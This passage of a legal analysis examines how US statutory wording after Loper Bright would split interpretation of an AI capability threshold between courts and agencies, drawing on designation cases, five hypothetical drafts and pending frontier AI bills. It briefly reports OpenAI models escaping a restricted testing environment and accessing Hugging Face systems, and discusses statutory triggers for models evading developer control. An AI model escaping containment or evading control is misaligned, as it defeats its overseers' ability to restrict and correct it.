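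The two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts, probably in part because one definition says "an adversary" and the other says "any person". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* attributes the later result to a broad interpretation that covers suppliers with no malicious purpose. But Lin also based her ruling on retaliation and the Department's poor reasoning, so she might have ruled for Anthropic under either definition. The appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the designation she reviewed. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so the broad interpretation may not last.

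### Disagreement over applying a term

In other fields, judges have disagreed more directly about who decides whether facts satisfy a statutory term. *Urias-Orellana* and *Bufkin* did not resolve that disagreement, because both depended on statutes with their own judicial review provisions.

In *Moctezuma-Reyes* the Sixth Circuit refused to let the immigration authorities define the phrase "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". In *Gonzalez-Juarez v. Bondi* (2025) the Ninth Circuit held that it would review for substantial evidence whether a particular family's circumstances met that standard. The rulings are compatible if judges can separate the meaning of the phrase from its application. If the authorities denied relief because a child's illness was treatable, one judge might treat that as a finding about the child and another as a general rule that treatable illnesses don't count.

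Labour law depends heavily on such judgments. Dalmat argues that the labour board's orders are always tied to particular facts, because the board applies broad words such as "coerce" and "interfere with" to events in one workplace. The *DJI* ruling gives him some support, because Garcia took the principle that courts give "substantial deference" to an agency's factual inferences from a 2025 labour case, *McLamb v. NLRB*. But inferring that a company receives subsidies is a smaller step than deciding that a manager's remark was coercive, so a court could defer on one and not the other.

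### From military suppliers to AI capability

In the designation cases, judges interpreted the definition themselves but deferred considerably to the agency on the evidence. The Department won on the evidence when it had recorded a reason that a reasonable person could accept, even if its only evidence was one news article. It had difficulty defending designations when it gave no public reason or gave one it had since abandoned. A developer would therefore usually have a better chance challenging an agency's definition than its test scores, unless the agency explained the scores badly.

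This pattern is tentative because it comes from a handful of decisions, most under one statute and all about national security, where courts are especially reluctant to second-guess the government. An ordinary regulator could not count on the same treatment. The net neutrality ruling shows that deference on facts may not help an agency outside that field if nobody disputes the facts.

Most of the military list's criteria also differ from "substantially automates" because they are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a site in a zone or holds a production licence. Congress made the list even easier to apply in 2024, when it added companies that the Chinese government has selected as a "Single Champion", and the Department cited that status when it listed DJI again in June 2026. The list's nearest equivalent to "substantially automates" is "contributes", which also leaves open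 how much is enough, and the D.C. Circuit has not said what it means.

An AI developer could also offer stronger evidence than DJI did. The Department pieced together evidence of DJI's subsidies from published sources, and DJI responded with an assertion by its lawyers. An AI developer can run its own tests and submit the results to the agency. Under *Universal Camera*, a judge would have to consider those results along with the agency's, so a developer with good data would have a better chance on the facts than DJI had.

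The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic* ruling is a poor guide to the example threshold for another reason. Congress defined a supply-chain "risk" as something a supplier "may" do, so a reasonable fear was close to what the Department had to show. The example threshold uses the word "automates", which would require more than a reasonable fear.

A dispute over a solar farm is probably a better comparison, because it concerned a measured technical capability. Federal law gives advantages to small power plants with a "power production capacity" of no more than 80 megawatts. The Montana farm's panels could generate 160 megawatts, but the equipment that converted their output for the grid could deliver only 80. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decided that the plant qualified. In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* (2023), the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision under *Chevron*, over a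 dissent. After *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, and in 2025 the circuit court decided for itself that the Commission had the better reading.

The parties agreed on the equipment's ratings but disagreed about whether to measure the panels or the whole plant. Their disagreement resembles the dispute over whether "system" means a bare model or a model with its tools and computing power. Although the capability could be measured precisely, the case was not a factual one, because the court first had to decide what Congress wanted measured. Because Congress had set the threshold at 80 megawatts, nobody then had to decide whether that amount was substantial.

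## How statutory wording moves the decision between court and agency

Congress wrote the 80-megawatt limit into the statute, so the judges in the solar farm case did not have to decide how much capacity is too much. It could instead have worded the statute to leave that question to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Anyone drafting the example threshold can likewise set the limit in the statute or leave it to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's best reading, and sometimes the best reading is that the agency has discretion.

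### Three kinds of delegation

The U.S. Supreme Court gave examples of three kinds of statute that delegate discretion:

- Some let an agency define a term. Federal wage law exempts certain workers who provide companionship to people unable to care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Another law requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" at a nuclear facility, and has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that phrase.
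- Some let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. The idea comes from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), in which Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Congress must settle important subjects itself but may leave lesser ones to others.
- Some use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". EPA, for example, regulates toxic emissions from power plants if its Administrator finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary".

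The authority to define a term is probably the most valuable of these to an agency. *Batterton v. Francis* (1977) concerned a welfare programme that paid benefits to families with an unemployed father. Congress had let a Secretary set the standards for unemployment, and the Secretary allowed states to exclude fathers who were out of work because of a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, holding that judges could not set it aside merely because they would have read "unemployment" differently. But the Secretary could not adopt a definition unrelated to any recognised concept of unemployment.

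After finding a delegation, the judge must still check the limits of that delegation and the agency's reasoning. EPA's reasoning failed in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) because the agency had found it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants without considering the cost, which it later estimated at $9.6 billion a year. Five Justices held that an agency cannot reasonably call a regulation appropriate while ignoring its cost.

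The Congressional Research Service reads the three kinds of delegation as examples, not a complete list, and notes that the Court left open whether Congress can delegate implicitly. A drafter who wants an agency to have discretion should therefore say so expressly.

### An invented record and five drafts

The effect of wording is easiest to see if the evidence stays the same. In this hypothetical record, an agency tested a system on 100 research tasks, and the system completed 60 of them without human help. People still direct every project in which the developer uses the system, choosing the topic, setting the plan and deciding when to change course. The developer accepts these facts, and the Secretary who heads the agency designates the system despite this human direction.

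Congress might have written the capability threshold in any of these ways:

1. The bare phrase: the duties apply to a system that "substantially automates AI research".
2. A definition by rule: they apply to a system that "substantially automates AI research, as defined by the Secretary by rule".
3. A determination on listed evidence: they apply "if the Secretary determines" that a system substantially automates AI research, after considering its performance on research tasks, its share of the developer's research work, and how far people direct that work.
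4. A number: they apply to a system that "completes at least 55 percent of the tasks" on a test named in the statute, without human help.
5. A review clause: Congress uses the bare phrase, but adds that a court must uphold the Secretary's application of it to a particular system if substantial evidence supports the result.

### The bare phrase

Under the bare phrase, the judge decides de novo whether a system counts as automating research that people direct. If it does, the next question is whether 60 percent is substantial. The agency decides that only if the judge accepts that Congress implicitly gave it authority to draw such lines, which courts and scholars dispute.

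The agency's lawyers would search the rest of the statute for a delegation. In the small-motor case, Congress told the Department of Energy to prescribe tests and efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not tell it to define them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests the Department could still argue that power to set standards implies power to define, though that argument would be less likely to succeed than its *Chevron* argument was. An agency with authority to test AI systems could make the same argument.

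In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the health department could not tell arbitrators in medical billing disputes how to weigh factors that Congress had listed. The department had authority to run the arbitration system, but the court held that Congress had left the weighing to the arbitrators.

The developer's best strategy would be to concede the 60 percent and argue only about human direction. If a system cannot "automate" research while people direct every project, the agency loses whatever the score. The agency could reply that "substantially" allows some human involvement. That reply is strong when people merely check finished work. It is weaker on this record, though the case still seems close to even, because people make the main decisions in every project and the system looks more like a very capable tool.

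Whichever side wins, the ruling would be hard to change. Under *Chevron*, an agency could sometimes replace a court's earlier reading of a statute with its own, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Cable v. Brand X* (2005). The Congressional Research Service concludes that *Loper Bright* probably ends this practice where Congress has not delegated interpretive authority. If a court held in 2028 that human direction keeps a system below the threshold, then in 2035 the agency would need a new statute to regulate a far more capable system that people still nominally direct.

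### A definition by rule

If Congress lets the Secretary define "substantially automates", the agency can decide whether a system qualifies when people direct its work. Suppose the agency adopts a rule, after public comment, that a system qualifies if it completes at least half of a representative set of research tasks unaided, even if people direct the projects. The system in the invented record then qualifies, and the judge no longer asks whether the agency's definition is the best reading of the phrase.

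The developer would have to attack the rule, and could argue, as *Batterton* allows, that the definition has no relationship to any recognised concept of automation. That argument would work against a rule covering every spell-checker researchers use, but would probably fail against one that requires the system to do half of the tasks alone, since people commonly call a factory's production automated even though managers decide what it makes.

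The developer might do better by challenging the agency's reasoning. A judge could set the rule aside as arbitrary if the agency never replied to comments that easy tasks dominated the test set, but the designation would probably survive if the agency had answered them sensibly. Among the drafts that don't specify the amount of automation, this one gives the agency its best chance on the hypothetical record.

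The placement of the words giving the Secretary power to define terms could change that. The wage law has the Secretary define "such terms", in the plural. If Congress instead wrote "substantially (as defined by the Secretary by rule) automates AI research", the Secretary could choose the amount of automation, but the judge would still decide the best meaning of "automates". The developer could then make its argument about human direction just as it could under the bare phrase.

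The words "by rule" also impose a delay, because the Secretary cannot define the phrase for the first time in the designation. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an agency can take from several months to several years to propose a rule, consider comments and publish a final version, which then usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads changed greatly within six months, so an ordinary rule could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

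Congress could shorten the process or set a deadline. An agency can also skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. But a developer could challenge the agency's claim of urgency, especially if the agency had known about the problem for months.

A delegated definition is easier to revise than a judicial one. The Labor Department's rules long applied the companionship exemption to care workers employed by outside agencies, and in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that choice. In 2013 the Department reversed its position, and an appeals court upheld the reversal. An agency regulating AI could therefore tighten its definition as systems improve. A new administration could also loosen it until no system qualified, provided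 it gave adequate reasons and stayed within the statute.

A delegation also does not guarantee a clear definition. The nuclear regulator defines a "substantial safety hazard" as a loss of a safety function that causes a "major reduction" in the protection of the public, which replaces one word of degree, "substantial", with another, "major". If an AI agency did the same, the developer and the agency would argue about the regulation instead of the statute.

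### A determination on listed evidence

If the statute applies when "the Secretary determines" that a system meets the threshold, a judge cannot make that finding for the Secretary. The D.C. Circuit relied on similar wording in the *DJI* case. The phrase also gives the agency a good claim to deference when it weighs a strong test score against evidence of human direction.

It is less clear that "determines" lets the Secretary decide what the threshold means. The Congressional Research Service treats "as determined by the Secretary" as wording that gives an agency the final say over a term. But the statutes the Supreme Court quoted as examples of giving an agency authority over meaning use "defined". The Secretary can determine that a system automates research without having the power to change what "automates" means, so a drafter who wants to delegate the meaning should probably write "defined".

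The list of evidence may help the agency more than the verb does. Congress told the Secretary to consider *how far* people direct the work, which would make little sense if any human direction settled the matter. The developer therefore loses much of what would be its best argument if the statute had the phrase without the list.

The developer could still argue that every item on the list is required. The FCC runs a subsidy programme under a statute that lists matters it "shall consider", including whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), according to the official syllabus, the U.S. Supreme Court treated each of the programme's criteria as mandatory. The developer would say that a system must likewise score well, do a large share of the work *and* run without much direction. The agency would reply that Congress listed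 kinds of evidence to weigh, not requirements to meet. The agency's reading of this draft seems better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding that no single item is necessary or sufficient.

The developer could also challenge how the Secretary applied the list. If the Secretary cited the 60 percent in the designation but never mentioned that people direct every project, a judge would probably send the decision back because the Secretary had ignored evidence that Congress required the agency to consider. If the Secretary explained that the system does most of the laborious work and that human direction takes up little of a project's time, the judge would probably uphold the designation, even if the judge would have given human direction more weight.

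The agency can use this draft without making a rule first. This disadvantages developers, who learn how the Secretary weighs the evidence only as designations accumulate. They also have less to challenge in court, because a case against one designation may leave the agency's general approach unchanged.

Congress could weaken review much further by letting the Secretary designate any system that the Secretary "deems" a danger. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The Court held that judges could not review that judgment under the APA, partly because the statute gave them no meaningful standard to apply. They could still hear constitutional claims. A statutory list of evidence gives judges such a standard, so they can review the Secretary's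 decision.

### A number on a named test

Numerical limits are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a federal law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Laboratories can test for that amount, so nobody has to decide whether a toy contains a "substantial" amount of lead. The report also cites a clean-air programme that requires permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.

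Suppose the agency's 100 tasks came from a test named in the AI statute, and the statute covers any system that scores at least 55 percent. Congress has then decided how much automation is enough, so neither the judge nor the agency has to. The system scored 60 percent, so it is covered. It doesn't matter that people direct every project, because Congress did not mention that. If Congress had required 65 percent, the agency would have lost, no matter how dangerous it thought the system was.

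The judge would still interpret the remaining words, such as "without human help", and the agency would still find the facts. A developer that disputed the record would claim that tasks had leaked into the training data or that the agency ran the wrong version of the test. Courts would defer to the agency when reviewing its findings on those claims. The agency's win on the invented record is most predictable under this draft.

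A numerical threshold can also be less exact than it looks. If the test draws its 100 tasks at random from a large collection, a score of 60 is consistent with an underlying success rate of about 50 to 70 percent. The developer could argue that "completes at least 55 percent of the tasks" refers to the underlying rate, and that one score does not prove the rate is that high. The judge would decide whether Congress meant the score or the underlying rate.

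If the statute's threshold is a test score, the statute must also specify who runs the test and how often, because a developer might prefer a low score to avoid new legal duties. A system with an underlying success rate of 60 percent has about a 13 percent chance of scoring below 55 percent on a single test. A developer that could run five independent tests and submit the lowest score would get below 55 percent about half the time.

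The larger problem is that the number becomes outdated. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that faster commercial computers soon made the definition obsolete, and that the Clinton administration repeatedly raised the limit to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, which raising the limit could not fix, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

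An AI test could fail in both ways. Cheap coding assistants might soon pass 55 percent, so the statute would cover products that Congress never worried about. Or laboratories might change how they do research until the test tasks no longer resembled it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. They also point out that a numerical threshold necessarily emphasises what people can measure, even if the risk is only partly measurable. On the invented record, a system that people direct in every project counts the same under the 55 percent threshold as one that runs a laboratory alone.

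A statute that names a private organisation's test raises a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. If Congress adopted a private test "as revised from time to time", the organisation that maintained it could change which companies had legal duties by making the tasks easier.

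The U.S. Supreme Court approved a safer arrangement in *Consumers' Research*. A private company projects how much money the FCC's subsidy fund will need, but the FCC reviews the projections, may revise them and makes the final decision. Congress could similarly name a fixed version of an AI test and let the Secretary decide whether to adopt a new one. That would protect the statute from the private-delegation objection but return part of the choice of test to the agency.

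### A review clause

Congress can also leave the phrase undefined and tell judges how to review the agency's use of it. One example is *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified* (12 U.S.C. 25b), which governs when federal banking law overrides a state's consumer finance law. One ground for overriding a state law is that it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's exercise of its powers. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, may decide whether it does.

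The statute requires courts reviewing the Comptroller's preemption decisions to apply almost exactly the factors from *Skidmore*. Congress enacted this requirement in 2010, withdrawing *Chevron* deference on this subject 14 years before *Loper Bright*. CSBS, an association of state bank supervisors, quotes an official explanation that Congress meant to undo broad standards the Comptroller had adopted in 2004. Its members enforce state banking laws, so they have an interest in emphasising that purpose.

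Under a separate subsection, the Comptroller cannot override a state law unless substantial evidence on the record supports the specific finding. Congress thus gave courts one standard for the agency's legal reasoning and another for its evidence. It also required the Comptroller to review each preemption decision at least every five years, an interval that would be far too long for AI but is easy to shorten.

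If Congress copied the bank provision into an AI statute, the developer in the invented record would be about as well off as under the bare phrase. The judge would consider the agency's view of human direction but would not have to accept it. The substantial evidence requirement would help the agency little, because the developer has already accepted the test results.

The fifth draft favors the agency more, because the judge must defer when the Secretary *applies* the phrase, not only when the Secretary finds facts. Congress would settle the dispute over mixed questions for this one statute by stating expressly the kind of rule that the Supreme Court had to infer from the immigration law's text and history in *Urias-Orellana*.

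The developer would respond, probably correctly, that the clause does not cover human direction, because whether human-directed research counts depends on what "automates" means. If the judge decides that it can count, she must let the Secretary treat 60 percent as substantial, unless no reasonable person could. Otherwise, the clause cannot save the designation. The agency is therefore better off than under the bare phrase, but it must still persuade the judge that directed research can count.

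Congress might try to extend the clause to the meaning of the statute's terms as well as their application. The Stop Corporate Capture Act, introduced in the House in 2023 and the Senate in 2024, would write a version of *Chevron* into the APA, according to the Congressional Research Service. Requiring courts to defer on meaning would invite the constitutional objection that Justice Thomas raised in *Loper Bright* and Justice Gorsuch shares. A clause limited to application would be easier to defend, since courts have long deferred to agencies on at least some applications.

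If a review clause relies on existing deference law, its effect can change when courts change that law. The bank provision also leaves unaffected, apart from preemption, "the deference that a court may afford" to the Comptroller's interpretations. In 2010 that deference included *Chevron*, but it no longer does. An AI statute that gave an agency "the usual deference" would have the same weakness, so Congress should state the standard in full.

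The statute should also specify whether section 706 applies. Researchers for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, have identified more than 600 other statutes that provide for review of particular agency actions. Many lack the wording on which *Loper Bright* relied, and the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether the ruling extends to them. The FRONTIER Act's review clause shows that drafters of AI laws have already started to consider review.

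### How much Congress can hand over

Defining terms by rule helps an agency most when its authority is broad. But the developer can then argue that Congress delegated too much power, or that it did not clearly delegate as much as the agency claims.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its legislative power to an agency. But it may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls this test remarkably lax. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935.

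In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined, six to three, to adopt a stricter rule. Telephone companies must pay into the FCC's subsidy fund, which supports service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the payments. Congress had instead required "sufficient" payments, which the Court read as setting both a minimum and a maximum, because the statute also described who should benefit and which services they should receive. According to the syllabus, the challengers' rule would uphold a statute that gave an agency boundless power apart from a numerical cap, but strike down one that set tight limits in words.

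The ruling helps the AI agency because Congress does not need to put a number on "substantially", at least for this purpose. The ruling may also let an agency respond to technical change, since the FCC's statute describes an "evolving" level of service. But the FCC had fixed criteria to apply as technology evolved. The phrase "as defined by the Secretary by rule" gives an AI agency much less guidance if Congress never explains elsewhere in the statute why it cares about automated research.

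The more power a statute gives an agency, the more guidance Congress must provide. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court wrote that Congress need not tell EPA how to define "country elevators", a minor category of grain storage facilities, but must give substantial guidance for air standards that affect the whole economy. A threshold for frontier AI is closer to the air standards. If the agency is to define the threshold by rule, a statement of purpose and a list of factors in the statute would make that definition much safer legally, and Congress could add them easily.

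Three Justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, including Justice Gorsuch, who argued in 2019 that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Under his approach, a developer could argue that the role people must play in AI research is a policy decision for Congress. His view lacks a majority for now. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the Court's interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine is fading, probably because ending *Chevron* and adopting the major questions doctrine addressed the same concern.

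The major questions doctrine is the more serious threat. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. It used this to shift electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that the phrase did not clearly authorise such a large change.

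*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says there is "no doubt" that rules requiring government approval for AI models will raise the major questions doctrine. It notes that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle. They think Congress need not list each policy, but the statute must make clear that the policy falls within the agency's power.

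A new statute that requires a Secretary to define a capability threshold and designate the systems that cross it would clear much of that hurdle, but it would not authorise every definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency with broad authority to define frontier models, which uses a compute limit for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new and economically important kind of system. A court inclined against regulation might say that Congress had not clearly authorised the change, even though the statute required the agency to update its definition.

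On the invented record, a rule that covers a system doing 60 percent of research tasks is fairly close to what Congress wrote. If the Secretary lowered the threshold to 10 percent and counted ordinary programming as AI research, the rule could cover coding tools throughout the economy, and the developer's objection would be much stronger. An express power to define terms therefore protects a rule better against a *Loper Bright* challenge than against a major questions challenge. Putting the threshold number in the statute largely avoids both challenges, because Congress has then chosen the scope itself.

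### Combining the drafts

Congress can combine these drafts. Like the 2023 executive order on AI, a statute could set an interim number and have an agency replace it. For the example threshold, Congress might combine a test score that applies immediately, a duty to replace it by rule within a year, a list of evidence for the Secretary to consider, and a clause on review.

Under such a statute, the system in the invented record would be covered on the first day because it scored 60 percent. The Secretary could later decide by rule that human direction of every project should count for more, and release the developer from its duties. A judge would check whether the statute allowed the rule and whether the Secretary had good reasons, but would not have to decide how much automation is substantial.

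The combination also creates new disputes. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the developer might argue that the interim number had expired, so Congress should specify that the number stays in force until a rule replaces it. If the rule covered a system that scored only 40 percent, the developer would argue that Congress had meant 55 to be the minimum. Congress could settle that question by stating whether the Secretary may lower the number, and by how much.

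Writing this much detail into a statute requires people who understand both AI tests and administrative law. The Congressional Research Service reports that witnesses at a House hearing within a month of *Loper Bright* disagreed on other points but agreed that Congress would need more and better staff to write more specific statutes. Without such staff, Congress is more likely to leave a phrase undefined, which makes it more likely that a judge will decide what it means.

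## How current bills and state laws divide the decision

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the leading frontier AI bills by the start of December 2026, and none of them uses the phrase "substantially automates AI research". A House incident-reporting bill has the closest wording, referring to models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Most drafters have instead used training compute to decide which models a law covers. That makes coverage fairly easy to determine, but an official, a judge or the developer later has to make the hard judgment about how dangerous a model is.

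### Coverage under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most detailed bill that would let the government halt a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. Their 22 July text defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Larger developers have more duties. For example, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety work.

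A dispute over coverage would therefore seldom involve what a model can do. A system that did 90 percent of a laboratory's research would fall outside the Act if its training used less compute than the limit. Developers can use one model to write practice problems for the next, and the Act does not specify whether the computation used to write them counts towards the limit. A judge would decide that question de novo, and would defer only to findings about how much computation the developer had used.

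The Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute limit by rule but not lower it. The new limit must be what the Under Secretary "determines is best calculated" to cover dangerous models and leave out the rest. Because this is an express delegation, a court would probably defer to the Under Secretary's choice between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27, but not to an attempt to lower the limit. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, a model that automates research could fall below the limit, and only Congress could bring it back within the Act.

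### Imminent catastrophic risk

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

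- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include automated research, so the Secretary could not stop the use of the system in the running example on that ground alone, even if it completed all 100 research tasks unaided. The Secretary would have to connect the research to one of the listed events, most plausibly by predicting that the system would help build a successor that evades control. The wording may allow this, because the definition refers to the developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", which need not be the same model. The developer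 would answer that a risk from a model nobody has built is too speculative to be material. A judge would decide whether the Act covers harm by a successor, leaving the Secretary to predict how likely that harm is.

The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and both adjectives describe the risk rather than the harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is two years away. On that reading, every existing catastrophic risk would qualify, and "imminent" would add almost nothing.

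That is probably not the best reading, because the drafters use the two terms for different purposes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers must report catastrophic risks arising from their models, while the private assessors refer only imminent ones to the Secretary. The developer could also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a woman spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. The Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to limit a very broad statutory definition. A court could use the ordinary meaning of "imminent" in the same way. Harm from automated research may build up over months or years, so the Secretary's power to act on it could depend on how a judge reads "imminent".

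### The grounds for setting an order aside

Under section 8(k)(4) of the FRONTIER Act, the district court may set aside, limit, suspend or stay a final order only if it finds the order "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". This wording matches section 706(2)(A) of the APA. The bill omits the APA's other grounds, including those for exceeding statutory authority and for lacking substantial evidence. It also omits the APA's instruction that courts decide all relevant questions of law.

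Judges should still decide questions of law for themselves, though government lawyers might argue that the drafters meant "only" to confine them to asking whether the Secretary was reasonable on both law and fact. An order that rests on a misreading of "imminent" is "not in accordance with law", and a judge cannot know whether the Secretary misread the word without deciding what it means. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court read the same phrase in the APA to cover any law, and held that the FCC had violated bankruptcy law by cancelling a bankrupt company's licences. It therefore matters little that exceeding statutory authority is not listed as a separate ground for review, since an official who exceeds that authority has also broken the law.

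A second reason is that the APA lets later statutes change its rules on judicial review only if they do so expressly. Section 8(k)(4) expressly limits the reasons for which a court may set an order aside, but it does not require the court to defer to the Secretary's interpretations. In *Urias-Orellana*, by contrast, the Supreme Court read the immigration statute to require deference and so avoided the *Loper Bright* question. The phrase "not in accordance with law" therefore probably leaves the Act's definitions to de novo review. To remove doubt, a drafter could add that the court decides questions of law independently.

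The government's better argument is that section 8 gives the Secretary the final authority to make the finding. That supports deference on the evidence and on predictions about a particular model. MeriTalk reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the Secretary had based an order on such an escape, a judge would decide whether a model "evades control" when it breaks one restriction but its developer can still switch it off. The Secretary would decide how likely a similar escape is to injure 50 people, and a court would ask only whether that conclusion was reasonable.

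The list omits the substantial-evidence standard, but that probably makes little difference, for the reason Scalia gave in 1984. The Secretary must also state the factual basis and main reasons for the finding in writing, so an order that contained only a heading, like the Defense Department's first explanation for calling DJI a contributor, would risk being set aside under any of these standards.

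The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding. A Secretary who publishes no methods avoids this duty and avoids lawsuits claiming that an official misapplied them. Arbitrary-and-capricious review might discourage this somewhat, because a court would be suspicious of a finding about a model's abilities that no test supported. It would be simpler for Congress to require the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date.

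### The first 45 days

The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment, and without advance warning if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order lasts up to 45 days. Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review the provisional one, even on a legal question, except for a claim that the Act or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional.

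The developer's immediate remedy is a hearing inside the Department, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The hearing officer could catch a mistake in the logs, but seems less likely to reject the Secretary's reading of "imminent" because the Secretary appointed the officer.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the text appears to give courts no later opportunity to review it. While the order is in effect, the Secretary's interpretation controls in practice, whatever *Loper Bright* requires. The Secretary can't simply repeat the order, because a second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. But 45 days is a long time for a model that its developer may replace within months. The arrangement may still be sensible if the danger is real, because a judge might need two weeks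 to learn the subject, which is too long to wait in an emergency.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison, so the developer could invoke the rule of lenity, as the challengers did in *Cargill*, and ask the court to resolve any remaining ambiguity in "present or impending" in its favour.

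### Bills that mention automated research

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to the example threshold. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

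The Secretary would define the threshold by rule, with some statutory guidance. A judge would check that the threshold concerned significant risks and that the Secretary gave "particular weight" to the kinds of behaviour that developers must report. Within those limits, if the regulation said "completes at least half of a representative set of research tasks", a court would probably defer to the Secretary's choice of number. It is less clear whether the regulation must name each model. If it must, the list would always lag behind the newest releases. If the Secretary can designate every model that meets a description, developers would have to apply the threshold to their own models first.

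A developer of a designated model must report certain events within seven days, including evidence that the model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate "the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI. This wording resolves several disputes that the example threshold leaves open. Engineering and running evaluations both count. Material acceleration is enough without automation, and the model needs only to have shown the ability, even if nobody uses it for research.

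But the word "unprompted" could undo most of this. People normally start a research system by asking it to do something, so, read literally, the clause could cover only a model that starts improving AI without being asked. The drafters may have meant a model that nobody had specifically told to display this ability, or one that needs no help once started. A court would choose among these readings de novo, unless it found that the bill's general rulemaking power let the Secretary define the word.

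The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A penalty case would require deciding what the company's staff believed, a question of fact, and whether a belief that there was no danger was reasonable, a mixed question of law and fact. The bill has no clause on judicial review, so the APA's usual standards would apply if the developer sued over a penalty the Secretary imposed.

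The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would measure automated AI research without regulating it. PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. The bill would require each new agreement to let NIST ask to what extent AI did the research behind the model, including how much of that work no human reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the model itself could "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research. According to MeriTalk, the office of Representative Pat Harrigan, a co-sponsor, said that testing would remain voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates.

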